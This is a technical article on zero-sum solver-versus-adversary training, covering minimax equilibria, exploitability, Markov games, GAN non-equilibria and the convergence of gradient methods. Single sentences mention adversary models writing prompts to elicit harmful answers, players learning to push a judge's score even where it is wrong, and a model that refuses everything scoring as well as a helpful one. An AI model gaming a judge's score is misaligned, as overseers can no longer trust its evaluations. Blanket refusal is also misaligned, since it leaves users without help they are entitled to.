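# Zero-sum games between a solver and an adversary as a training method, from GANs to language models

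## What is a zero-sum training game, and what does its equilibrium promise?

A zero-sum training game trains a machine-learning model against an opponent whose gains are exactly the model's losses. The solver is the model that the training is meant to improve, and the adversary is the opponent, which earns reward whenever the solver fails. Usually both learn. As the adversary gets better at finding mistakes, the solver practices on the ones it still makes, and no engineer has to list them beforehand. Researchers have used the method to generate realistic images, to play Go and poker, to make simulated robots withstand disturbances and to make language models harder to misuse. Names for the two players vary across these fields. The solver may be called the protagonist, defender, generator or student, and the adversary may be called the attacker, discriminator, proposer or critic.

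Much of the theory predates machine learning. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about zero-sum games in 1928, and *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) extended the subject to games that run over many steps. The training method's main theoretical attraction comes from this work. No permitted opponent can push the expected score of a solver at equilibrium below a fixed minimum. Neural networks do not meet all the conditions of von Neumann's theorem, so this guarantee applies to them only in part.

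### Players, policies and payoffs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) determine the probabilities. An action is a move for a chess program and, for a language model, either the next fragment of text or the whole reply, depending on how we choose to define it.

Let u(π, α) denote the solver's expected payoff when the solver uses policy π and the adversary uses policy α. The game is zero-sum if the adversary's payoff is always −u(π, α). In chess, the two players' scores (1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw, 0 for a loss) add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting 1/2 from each score gives a zero-sum game with the same best moves.

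Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy so that the reward rises. Nobody shows it the correct action. Policy-gradient methods make the adjustment directly on the weights. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the program plays an episode to its end, adds up the reward R, and moves its weights θ by a small step η:

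θ ← θ + η · R · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the action the program took in situation s_t. The sum points in the direction that makes those actions more likely, so a high reward for the episode reinforces them and a negative reward discourages them. In the two-player version in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021), both players run this update on the same episodes with opposite signs. Each player sees only its own actions, the rewards and the state of play, and treats the other as part of its surroundings.

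### Where the adversary acts

An adversary can choose the solver's input. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier as the solver and an adversary that adds noise to the image to make the classifier fail. An attacker that writes prompts to get a harmful answer from a language model has the same role, as does a proposer rewarded for setting problems the solver gets wrong.

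Other adversaries disturb the environment while the solver acts in it, instead of changing the input. They may push a simulated robot off balance, change the friction of the floor or move the walls of a maze. Researchers call this robust reinforcement learning.

The adversary can also judge what the solver produces. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the solver is a generator that turns random noise into images, and the adversary is a discriminator that tries to tell real images from generated ones. A critic that looks for errors in a language model's answer plays a similar role.

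Finally, the adversary can play the same game from the other side, as in chess, Go or poker. The adversary is then often the solver itself or an earlier copy of it, which is called self-play.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) groups GANs, robust reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and debates between language models together as zero-sum games between neural networks. In practice, such games differ in where the payoff comes from. In chess the rules determine it, and in a GAN it depends on the known origin of each image. A game between language models often needs a judge, which is another model or program that scores the exchange. Both players then learn to shift the judge's score in their favor, even where the score is wrong.

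### The objective and the minimax theorem

The solver's objective is

max_π min_α u(π, α)

The inner minimum is the solver's payoff against the adversary strategy that hurts it most. That strategy is the adversary's best response, meaning the one that scores highest against a fixed opponent. The outer maximum selects the solver policy with the highest worst-case payoff.

In this formula, the solver commits to a policy first, and the adversary replies with full knowledge of it. In the reverse order, min_α max_π u(π, α), the adversary commits first and the solver replies. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the solver's payoff is at least as high in the reverse order. The interesting case is when the two payoffs are equal.

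Rock-paper-scissors shows why they can differ. The table gives the solver's payoff for each pair of actions.

| Solver plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each player must choose a single action, called a pure strategy. If the solver commits first, it gets −1, because the adversary then picks the action that beats the solver's, and if the adversary commits first, the solver gets 1. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because a player who is losing or drawing can always win by switching.

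A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, once both players may mix, the two orders of play give the same number:

max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q) = v

Here p and q are the players' probabilities, and v is the value of the game, the payoff the solver can guarantee against any allowed adversary. A pair of strategies that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

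We can find the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with a few lines of algebra. Let the solver play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its expected payoff is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so the smallest cannot be above zero. It equals zero only when all three are zero, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. The value is therefore 0 and the optimal strategy is uniform. For larger tables, we can solve the same problem with a linear program, a standard computation that finds the largest v such that some set of probabilities earns at least v against every opposing action.

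Mixing helps because it makes the expected payoff linear in each player's probabilities, so a strategy halfway between two others earns exactly the average of what they earn. Later versions of the theorem require only a continuous payoff that is concave in the maximiser's choice (a halfway choice earns at least the average) and convex in the minimiser's (a halfway choice concedes at most the average), with both sets of choices convex, closed and bounded. Mathematicians call such a payoff convex-concave.

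A small game shows what happens when one of these properties is missing. The solver picks a number x between 0 and 1, the adversary picks y in the same range, and the solver earns (x − y)², the squared distance between them. This payoff is convex in x, but the theorem requires it to be concave. If the solver commits first, the adversary copies its number and the solver earns 0. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is 1/2, and the solver then picks 0 or 1 and earns 1/4. The order of moves stops mattering if the solver can randomize. By picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, it earns (y² + (1 − y)²)/2 on average, which is at least 1/4 for any y.

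Zero-sum equilibria have a further convenience that equilibria in other games lack. Suppose (π₁, α₁) and (π₂, α₂) are both equilibria. Since neither player gains by switching,

u(π₁, α₁) ≤ u(π₁, α₂) ≤ u(π₂, α₂) ≤ u(π₂, α₁) ≤ u(π₁, α₁)

and the chain ends where it began, so all four payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium has the same value, and a solver strategy from one works with an adversary strategy from another. The players never have to agree on which equilibrium to play, and a solver can keep its own half of any equilibrium and discard the adversary after training.

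### Exploitability

A solver in the middle of training is rarely at equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far off it is. Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against the solver than the value of the game to that opponent. It is zero at equilibrium.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 1/2, and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. On average, an opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 1/4 per round. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average gain of 1/4 per round. Paper is the best response, and since the value of the game is 0, the player's exploitability is 1/4. A player who chooses uniformly has exploitability 0, because no opponent can gain against them on average.

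In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to a pair of strategies. They add up how much each player loses, relative to the game's value, against a best response, and call the total NashConv. They divide NashConv by the number of players to get exploitability.

Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole tree of possible play. This is barely feasible for limit two-player Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit form, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. But if one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so Timbers and colleagues train an approximate best response. Its winnings give a lower bound on what an exact best response would win. If it wins, the fixed policy has a weakness, but if it fails, training may have missed one.

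An agent's scores in ordinary matches can greatly understate how exploitable it is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, with A2C, a common policy-gradient algorithm. It lost an average of 0.72 per game to a player made with CFR+, an algorithm for computing equilibria. But its NashConv was 4.78, which means it would lose about 2.4 per game to an exact best response. By this measure, the agent was slightly worse than a player choosing its actions uniformly at random, which has a NashConv of 4.74.

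Exploitability does not distinguish a strong chess program that loses to a single clever line of play from a program that resigns every game, because both are maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs before it wins.

### Games over many steps

Robots, board games and conversations involve sequences of actions. The standard model for these is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) credits Shapley with the first general model of a game that changes over time. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) applied the model to reinforcement learning, where the usual theory had treated any other agent as a fixed part of the environment.

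At each step of a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players observe a state s and choose actions at the same time, a for the solver and b for the adversary. The solver receives a reward R(s, a, b) and the adversary receives −R(s, a, b). The game then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). A discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight, and can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each step.

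The minimax idea applies state by state. Let V(s) be the value of the game starting from s, and Q(s, a, b) the value of playing a against b there and playing optimally afterwards. Then

Q(s, a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′)

V(s) = max_p min_b Σ_a p(a) · Q(s, a, b)

The equation for V describes a table game like rock-paper-scissors, with Q as the payoffs and p as the solver's probabilities over its actions. A Markov game is thus a collection of table games, one for each state, whose payoffs depend on the values of the states that follow. Shapley proved that with finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium exists in which each player's policy depends only on the current state.

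That policy may have to be random, because each player must act without knowing the other's current move. When players alternate moves and see everything, as in chess, a deterministic policy does just as well. Poker players also alternate moves, but they need to randomize because some cards are hidden.

### What changes when the players are neural networks

The minimax theorem concerns choices of probabilities, while training changes weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe many neural games as having a hidden convex-concave structure, meaning that the payoff has the convex-concave shape the theorem needs as a function of the networks' outputs, but not as a function of their weights. Even rock-paper-scissors has this structure if each player turns three weights into three probabilities with the softmax function, the usual last step of a policy network. As one weight rises, its probability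 follows an S-shaped curve, which is convex at first and then concave. *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) notes that adding a regularisation term that rewards randomness does not fix this.

In games with many steps, the payoff can fail to be concave in the solver's parameters even without a neural network. Suppose the solver earns 1 only if it goes left in two different states, one after the other, and its parameters are the probabilities of going left in each. A policy that never goes left earns 0 and one that always does earns 1, but the policy halfway between them earns 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, less than their average of 1/2. Without concavity, the general guarantee of an equilibrium no longer applies, but an equilibrium can still exist, and Shapley's theorem guarantees one in this case.

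Jin and colleagues give an example of a game with no equilibrium in definite choices, not even one that holds only against small changes. The solver picks an angle x, the adversary picks an angle y, and the solver's payoff is sin(x + y). Whoever moves second can set the sum to any angle, so the solver gets −1 if it moves first and 1 if it moves second. At any pair of angles, at least one player can improve by changing its angle slightly. As in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to randomize. A player who draws the angle uniformly at random guarantees an average payoff of 0.

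Actual training games can have this defect. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove it for several standard GAN payoffs in a simple setting. The real data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1, and a constraint on the generator's weights keeps the spread of its samples at 1 or less. The generator therefore cannot match the data, and the closest it can come is a bell curve that has the right centre but is too narrow. The discriminator's best response is to treat points far from the centre as real. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the generator does better by shifting all its samples outwards, which makes them less like the data, and the discriminator must change again. If instead the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the discriminator favours points near the centre, and the generator gains nothing by moving away.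 In that case an equilibrium exists for the two Wasserstein versions of the GAN payoff.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested GANs trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces. After 200,000 training steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective this way. In all six experiments (two datasets, each with three kinds of GAN), its objective improved quickly while its images became much worse. The GANs had therefore produced good images without being at equilibrium, and the quality of those images depended on continuing to train the discriminator.

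Theorists have proposed substitutes for the Nash equilibrium. One is the local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by making a small change to its weights. This guarantees less, because an adversary with quite different weights may still do serious damage. A local Nash equilibrium may also fail to exist, as in the example with the angles.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player moves first and the other plays a best response. When the solver moves first, the equilibrium is the solution of max_π min_α u(π, α), and it guarantees the solver a minimum payoff whether or not a Nash equilibrium exists. Jin and colleagues argue that this concept suits GANs and adversarial training better than Nash equilibrium does, because the discriminator is designed to respond to a given generator, and the noise to a given classifier. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*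 (2023) takes the same view of most machine-learning applications. A Stackelberg solution always exists if the payoff is continuous and the sets of weights are closed and bounded. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version, the local minimax point, in which the leader makes a small change and the follower makes a small adjustment in reply. One of their examples, with the sign flipped so that the solver maximises, is the payoff x² − 5xy + y². The point where x and y are both 0 is not a local Nash equilibrium, because if the adversary stays at y = 0, the solver earns x² by moving. But the adversary's best reply to x is y = 5x/2, which leaves the solver with −21x²/4, so a solver that expects a reply should stay at 0.

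Gradient training can fail to stop even at the true Stackelberg solution. Suppose the solver chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximize the payoff cos y − 0.2xy, and the adversary chooses y between −2π and 2π to minimize it. The solver's best commitment is x = 0, against which y = π and y = −π are equally damaging. If the solver moves to a positive x, the adversary's best reply is near π, and if it moves to a negative x, the best reply is near −π. Both moves leave the solver worse off. Yet while the adversary is at π, the solver's gradient points towards negative x, so the solver moves that way and becomes vulnerable to the reply near −π.

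A solver that keeps several networks and draws one at random for each game is playing a mixed strategy. With this kind of mixing, the theorem holds again and the two orders of play give the same value, provided the payoff is continuous and the sets of weights are closed and bounded. Jin and colleagues show that a finite collection of networks can come within any chosen distance of that value if there is a limit on how fast the payoff can change. However, the number of networks in their bound grows with the number of the adversary's weights, which makes the construction impractical for an adversary with billions of weights. If the payoff is discontinuous, the two orders can disagree even with mixing, and for some payoffs on the unit square they give 1/3 and 3/7.

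Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that single networks can get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in a class of hidden convex-concave games. This happens with high probability when the two players take turns updating and their two-layer networks are wide enough and have suitable random starting weights. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training samples. The proof does not cover deep networks or language models.

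### What the solver gets at equilibrium, and what it does not

A solver that plays its Nash equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game, on average, against every adversary in the allowed set. This includes adversaries that know its policy completely and adversaries that never appeared in training. Testing the solver against a collection of opponents cannot establish this guarantee, because the test covers only those opponents. The guaranteed value can be low, however. For example, if the adversary may replace a picture with any other picture, no image classifier can guarantee accuracy much better than guessing.

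An equilibrium solver does not take full advantage of weak opponents. Against the player who favours rock, the uniform strategy earns 0 per round, while always playing paper earns 1/4. But always playing paper is riskier, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time.

Littman measured this trade-off in simplified soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two players move at the same time and score by carrying the ball into a goal. He trained some players with ordinary Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates how good each action is, and others with minimax-Q, which estimates the worst case over the opponent's replies. A Q-learner trained against a random opponent won about 11,200 games against that opponent in 100,000 steps of play. The better of the two minimax players won about 7,150 in the same number of steps.

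Littman then froze each player and trained a new challenger to beat it. Both Q-learners, one of which had practised against another Q-learner, won no games against their challengers, because they had settled on deterministic play and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax players won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games. At equilibrium they would have won as often as they lost, so a million steps of training had not been enough to reach it.

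The guarantee also covers only the strategies in the adversary's allowed set. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors solver trains against an adversary that can play only rock and scissors. The solver's equilibrium strategy is to play rock with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3, which wins at least 1/3 of a point per round on average against any mixture of rock and scissors. Against an opponent that always plays paper, the same strategy loses 2/3 of a point per round on average, even though it was optimal for the training game. In practice the allowed set may be all noise below a certain strength, all forces up to a certain size, or the prompts a particular attacker model can write. Someone has to judge whether that set resembles what the solver will meet in use.

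An equilibrium also does not determine a single behaviour. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, but two solver policies with the same guarantee can differ in anything the payoff leaves out. If the payoff counts only harmful answers, a language model that refuses every request has as good a guarantee as one that is both safe and helpful. Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that if a GAN's generator is flexible enough to reproduce its training images exactly, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which it does so and the discriminator, unable to tell the copies from the originals, gives every image the same score. The generator has then learned nothing beyond its training images.

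## Why can two learners fail to converge, and what makes them settle?

A game can have an equilibrium that training never reaches. When two players learn by gradient steps, each player's steps change the problem the other faces, and the pair may circle the equilibrium forever or drift away from it. This happens even in a game small enough to work through by hand, where each player controls one number and there is a single equilibrium.

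### Circling the equilibrium

The solver chooses a number x to minimise the product xy, and the adversary chooses a number y to maximise it. If either player picks anything other than 0, the other can gain without limit, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0).

In gradient descent-ascent, both players take a step of size h in the direction that improves their own result, given what the other is doing now. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so the update is

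x_new = x − h·y

y_new = y + h·x

Suppose x and y are both positive. The solver lowers x and the adversary raises y. Once x turns negative, the adversary starts to lower y, and once y is negative too, the solver raises x again. The pair travels around the equilibrium, but the path does not close. If we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

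Each step moves at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside that circle. With step size h, every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + h². At h = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

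*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which several such methods converge when the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's numbers when the other's stay fixed. Simultaneous gradient steps always diverge. If the players alternate, so that the adversary responds to the solver's new x, the pair can stay on a closed cycle. In the xy game with step size h below 2, alternating steps keep the quantity x² + y² − hxy constant, which confines the players to an ellipse around the equilibrium, so they neither diverge nor converge.

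Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous move to the next one, often speeds up ordinary training. But Zhang and Yu prove that on bilinear games, training with momentum never converges when the players move simultaneously. When they alternate, it can converge only if at least one player's momentum is negative, which undoes part of that player's last move.

The xy game also arises in a simple GAN. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the data follow a bell curve with an unknown centre v. The generator shifts random noise by θ, and the discriminator scores each point with a linear function with weights w. The payoff works out to w·(v − θ), which is again a product, and the equilibrium is at θ = v and w = 0. In simulations with the discriminator's weights capped at 10, θ kept circling v. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra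 training steps for the discriminator all narrowed the cycle, but none removed it.

### Steps that look ahead

Suppose both players could use the gradient at the point where they are about to arrive:

x_new = x − h·y_new

y_new = y + h·x_new

The same algebra now gives the opposite result, with each step dividing the squared distance by 1 + h². The direction of movement at the point where the players arrive is turned slightly towards the equilibrium, so using that direction keeps them inside the circle. This is the proximal point method. It requires the players to solve an equation to find out where they will arrive, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. Zhang and Yu describe two methods that need less computation, extragradient and the optimistic update, as approximations to the proximal point method when steps are small.

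Korpelevich proposed extragradient in 1976. Both players take a trial step, measure the gradients there, go back to where they started and take the real step with the gradients they found. From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). The gradients at that point tell the solver to lower x, which the gradients at the starting point did not, so the real step ends at (0.99, 0.1). In general,

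x_new = (1 − h²)·x − h·y

y_new = (1 − h²)·y + h·x

This is the plain gradient step with an added pull of strength h² towards the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is 0.9901 when h = 0.1, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.61 of its initial value. Each step requires two gradient computations.

The optimistic update, which Popov introduced in 1980, replaces the trial step with a prediction. If the gradient changed by a certain amount in the last step, it will probably change by a similar amount in the next. The best guess at the next gradient is then the current one plus the latest change, or twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

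x_{t+1} = x_t − 2h·y_t + h·y_{t−1}

y_{t+1} = y_t + 2h·x_t − h·x_{t−1}

If h is below 1/2, the squared distance is multiplied by (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2 at each step after the first few. For h = 0.1, this factor is about 0.990. If the players start with no earlier movement to extrapolate from, the distance after 100 steps is again 0.61 of its starting value, using half as many gradient computations as extragradient.

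The optimistic update predicts better when the opponent changes less between updates. Daskalakis and colleagues tested it with GANs that generate short DNA sequences, training 50 models for each setting. When they chose each model by its discriminator's loss on held-out data, the optimistic update came closer to the true distribution than ordinary gradient variants. It worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five, which fits the explanation, since a discriminator that updates five times between predictions is harder to predict.

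Their theorem for bilinear games guaranteed only that the players end up near the equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the step size. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) later gave the exact limit on the step size h for games whose payoff matrix A is square and invertible. The optimistic update converges from every starting point if h is below 1/(√3·‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. At or above that limit, it fails to converge from some starting points. In the xy game the limit is about 0.577.

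Their formula depends only on h², so the players also reach the equilibrium of a bilinear game when h is negative. A negative h means that each player steps in the direction that worsens its own payoff. Convergence alone is therefore poor evidence that the players are optimising anything.

Even in bilinear games, convergence can be slow. When each player controls several numbers, some pairs of them may interact much more strongly than others. Zhang and Yu use κ for the ratio of the strongest interaction to the weakest. When κ is large and both methods use their best settings, each step of extragradient reduces the distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of about 2/κ², and each step of the optimistic update with simultaneous steps reduces it by about 1/(6κ²). For κ = 100, reducing the distance tenfold takes roughly 11,500 steps of extragradient or 138,000 optimistic steps.

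### The average and the last iterate

In the xy game, plain gradient training produces something useful if we average the strategies instead of using the current one. With a step size of h = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium once in about 63 steps. They finish 1.37 times as far from it as they started, but the average of those 63 points is only 0.06 times the starting distance away, because points on opposite sides cancel.

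More generally, if the payoff is convex-concave, the players' choices lie in bounded sets and the step size is proportional to 1/√T, then the average of their choices after T steps is within order 1/√T of equilibrium. Much of the older theory of learning in games consists of guarantees like this. But as Anagnostides and Penna point out, a guarantee about averages can hold whether the players settle or cycle forever.

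In a tabular game, we can average the probabilities of each action. But averaging the weights of neural networks generally does not average their policies. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes two workarounds. One is to store many snapshots of the network and draw one at random for each game, which takes a lot of memory. The other is to train a second network to imitate the average, which introduces errors. A developer who keeps only the final network needs a guarantee about the last iterate, the strategy held when training stops.

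In bilinear games, the optimistic update and extragradient guarantee last-iterate convergence, meaning that the players' current strategies converge and not just their averages, when the players see exact gradients. In reinforcement learning, players see only the rewards of the actions they tried. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes last-iterate convergence fundamentally slower. It studies a table game whose payoffs the players do not know in advance, and players who learn independently, without communicating or seeing each other's actions. In this setting, no algorithm can guarantee that the exploitability of its current strategies, measured as a root mean square, falls faster than T^(−1/4) after T rounds. A rate of T^(−1/2) is possible if the players only have to output an average strategy. At these rates, cutting exploitability tenfold takes about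 10,000 times as many rounds for the current strategies and 100 times as many for the average.

The proof rests on a small game in which the solver has two actions and so does the adversary. The entries are the solver's probability of losing:

| Solver's action | against adversary's action 1 | against adversary's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The solver's best mixture depends on whether the small number ε is positive or negative, which the solver does not know. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses each action half the time. Both of the solver's actions then lose half the time whatever ε is, so the solver learns nothing about ε by playing. It can learn about ε only while the adversary is away from equilibrium, but last-iterate convergence requires the adversary to approach equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues also give two algorithms that match the bound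 up to constants and logarithmic factors. If players could see each other's actions, they could estimate the whole table and recover the faster rate.

Methods that converge with exact gradients can also fail to converge because of noise alone. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* reports that the optimistic version of multiplicative weights may not converge when gradients are noisy. Multiplicative weights is an algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff. The paper adds a "mutation" term to the update, which makes the last iterate converge to a point near the equilibrium, but not to the equilibrium itself. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that even without noise, the best possible last-iterate rate for bilinear games is still not fully understood.

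### Adding a penalty

Another way to stop the cycling is to change the game. Suppose we add a·x²/2 to the solver's cost in the xy game and subtract a·y²/2 from the adversary's gain, so that both pay for moving away from 0. To keep the game zero-sum, each player also receives what the other pays, which does not affect anyone's gradient. The plain gradient step becomes

x_new = (1 − ha)·x − h·y

y_new = (1 − ha)·y + h·x

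and the squared distance changes by a factor of (1 − ha)² + h². This is below 1 whenever h is smaller than 2a/(1 + a²). With a = h = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901 and the distance falls to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps.

Extragradient gives exactly the same numbers, because the two updates are identical when a = h. But extragradient pulls the players towards the equilibrium wherever it lies, while the penalty pulls them towards 0, which happens to be the equilibrium of this game. If the payoff is (x − 1)(y − 1) instead, the equilibrium is (1, 1), but training with the same penalty converges to about (1.09, 0.89), the equilibrium of the penalized game.

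Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, turned this idea into an algorithm for policies called magnetic mirror descent. Each player chooses its next policy as

π_{t+1} = argmax_π { E_π[q_t] − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t) }

Here q_t is the estimated payoff of each action against the current opponent, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy ρ is the "magnet", often the policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The last term limits how far the policy moves in one step. It vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it does not affect where training ends. The magnet term remains, damping the rotation and shifting the equilibrium.

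Sokota and colleagues prove that, for general convex-concave payoffs, the last iterate converges if the step size η is at most α/L², where L limits how fast the gradients can change. Each step then divides the distance to the regularised equilibrium, in a suitable measure, by at least 1 + ηα. With α = 0 and ordinary squared distance, the algorithm becomes gradient descent-ascent, which cycles or diverges. The bound is tight in the xy game with the magnet at 0 and α = η = 0.1, where the squared distance shrinks by a factor of exactly 1.01 per step.

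With a uniform magnet, the players end at a quantal response equilibrium, where each action's probability is proportional to exp(q/α). Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The solver wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, both show heads with probability 0.4 and the solver earns an average of 0.2 per round. With α = 1, the solver shows heads 49% of the time, and an opponent who always shows tails limits it to about 0.02 per round, so its exploitability is 0.18. With α = 0.1, it shows heads 41% of the time and its exploitability is 0.017. A smaller α leaves the solver less exploitable at the end, but the theorem then requires smaller steps, so training takes longer. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* combines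 the penalty with extragradient steps and also reaches this kind of equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

One compromise is to start with a strong magnet and weaken it during training. Another is to move the magnet to the current policy from time to time. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known proof that either approach converges for magnetic mirror descent.

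The proof by Sokota and colleagues covers games over many steps only if each player represents its policy as a list of probabilities for whole sequences of its own actions. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy separately in each situation, using payoffs from sampled games. Magnetic mirror descent also converged in this form in their tests on small games, but they did not prove convergence.

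Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of learning in games with hidden information, such as poker. Earlier algorithms with guarantees used counterfactual values, which weight an action's payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent lead the game to the point where the player acts, ignoring the player's own earlier choices. Estimating these values from sampled games requires dividing by the player's own probability of reaching that point, so the estimates can be enormous when that probability is tiny. Liu and colleagues include the player's probability in the weight, which lets them estimate values from sampled games without this division, and they adapt the penalty and the learning rates to the new weighting.

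Their guarantee is for the best iterate, which may not be the last. With step sizes of order 1/√T, at least one of the T policies comes within order 1/√T of the regularised equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors. To find that policy, the developer has to measure exploitability regularly during training, which is hard in large games. The regularised equilibrium has exploitability of order τ in the original game, where τ is the strength of the penalty. The theorem also requires a separate set of probabilities for each situation, some forced exploration, and a lower learning rate for decisions early in the game than for later ones, so it does not cover neural networks. In experiments on four small games, Liu and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout, and their method still had lower exploitability than the alternatives in every comparison but one.

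### Games without a convex-concave payoff

In games outside the convex-concave class, convergence does not guarantee a solution. In *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) studied which points can attract gradient descent and its optimistic variant when the payoff is any smooth function. Both methods can stop only at critical points, where both players' gradients are zero. A critical point is stable if small disturbances around it do not grow. Under mild conditions, both methods avoid the unstable critical points from almost every random start.

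They then compared the stable points with the local Nash equilibria, which they call local min-max points. For small steps, they proved that

local min-max points ⊂ stable points of gradient descent-ascent ⊂ stable points of the optimistic update

The first inclusion requires that the game has no direction of pure rotation around the point, which rules out the xy game. Both inclusions can be strict, so either method may converge to points that are not local min-max points, and the optimistic update may converge to more such points.

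For example, suppose the solver chooses x to minimise the payoff −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, and the adversary chooses y to maximise it. Gradient descent-ascent converges to (0, 0) from nearby, although the solver could lower the payoff by moving x in either direction while y stays at 0. This may not be a bad outcome if the adversary gets to respond. Its best reply is y = 0.6x, which makes the payoff 0.055x², and the solver minimises that by staying at 0. Jin and colleagues call such a point a local minimax point, using a definition in which one player commits first.

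The payoff x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy has no such defence. At (0, 0), the adversary is at the lowest point of y²/2, the term it is trying to maximise. Plain gradient steps spiral away from this point, but the optimistic update damps the rotation, as it does in the xy game, and converges to (0, 0).

Daskalakis and Panageas measured how often learners settle at a critical point that is not a local min-max point. Their first test was a two-number game with five critical points, one of which is a local min-max point. From 10,000 random starts, gradient descent-ascent reached that point 78% of the time and ended at a different critical point 19% of the time. The optimistic update reached it in only 35.4% of runs and ended at a different critical point in 54.8%. The remaining runs did not converge. In a second game, with five numbers per player and a local min-max point planted at the origin, the optimistic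 update reached that point in 87% of runs, compared with 79.3% for gradient descent-ascent. The optimistic update's extra stability can therefore help or hurt, depending on the game.

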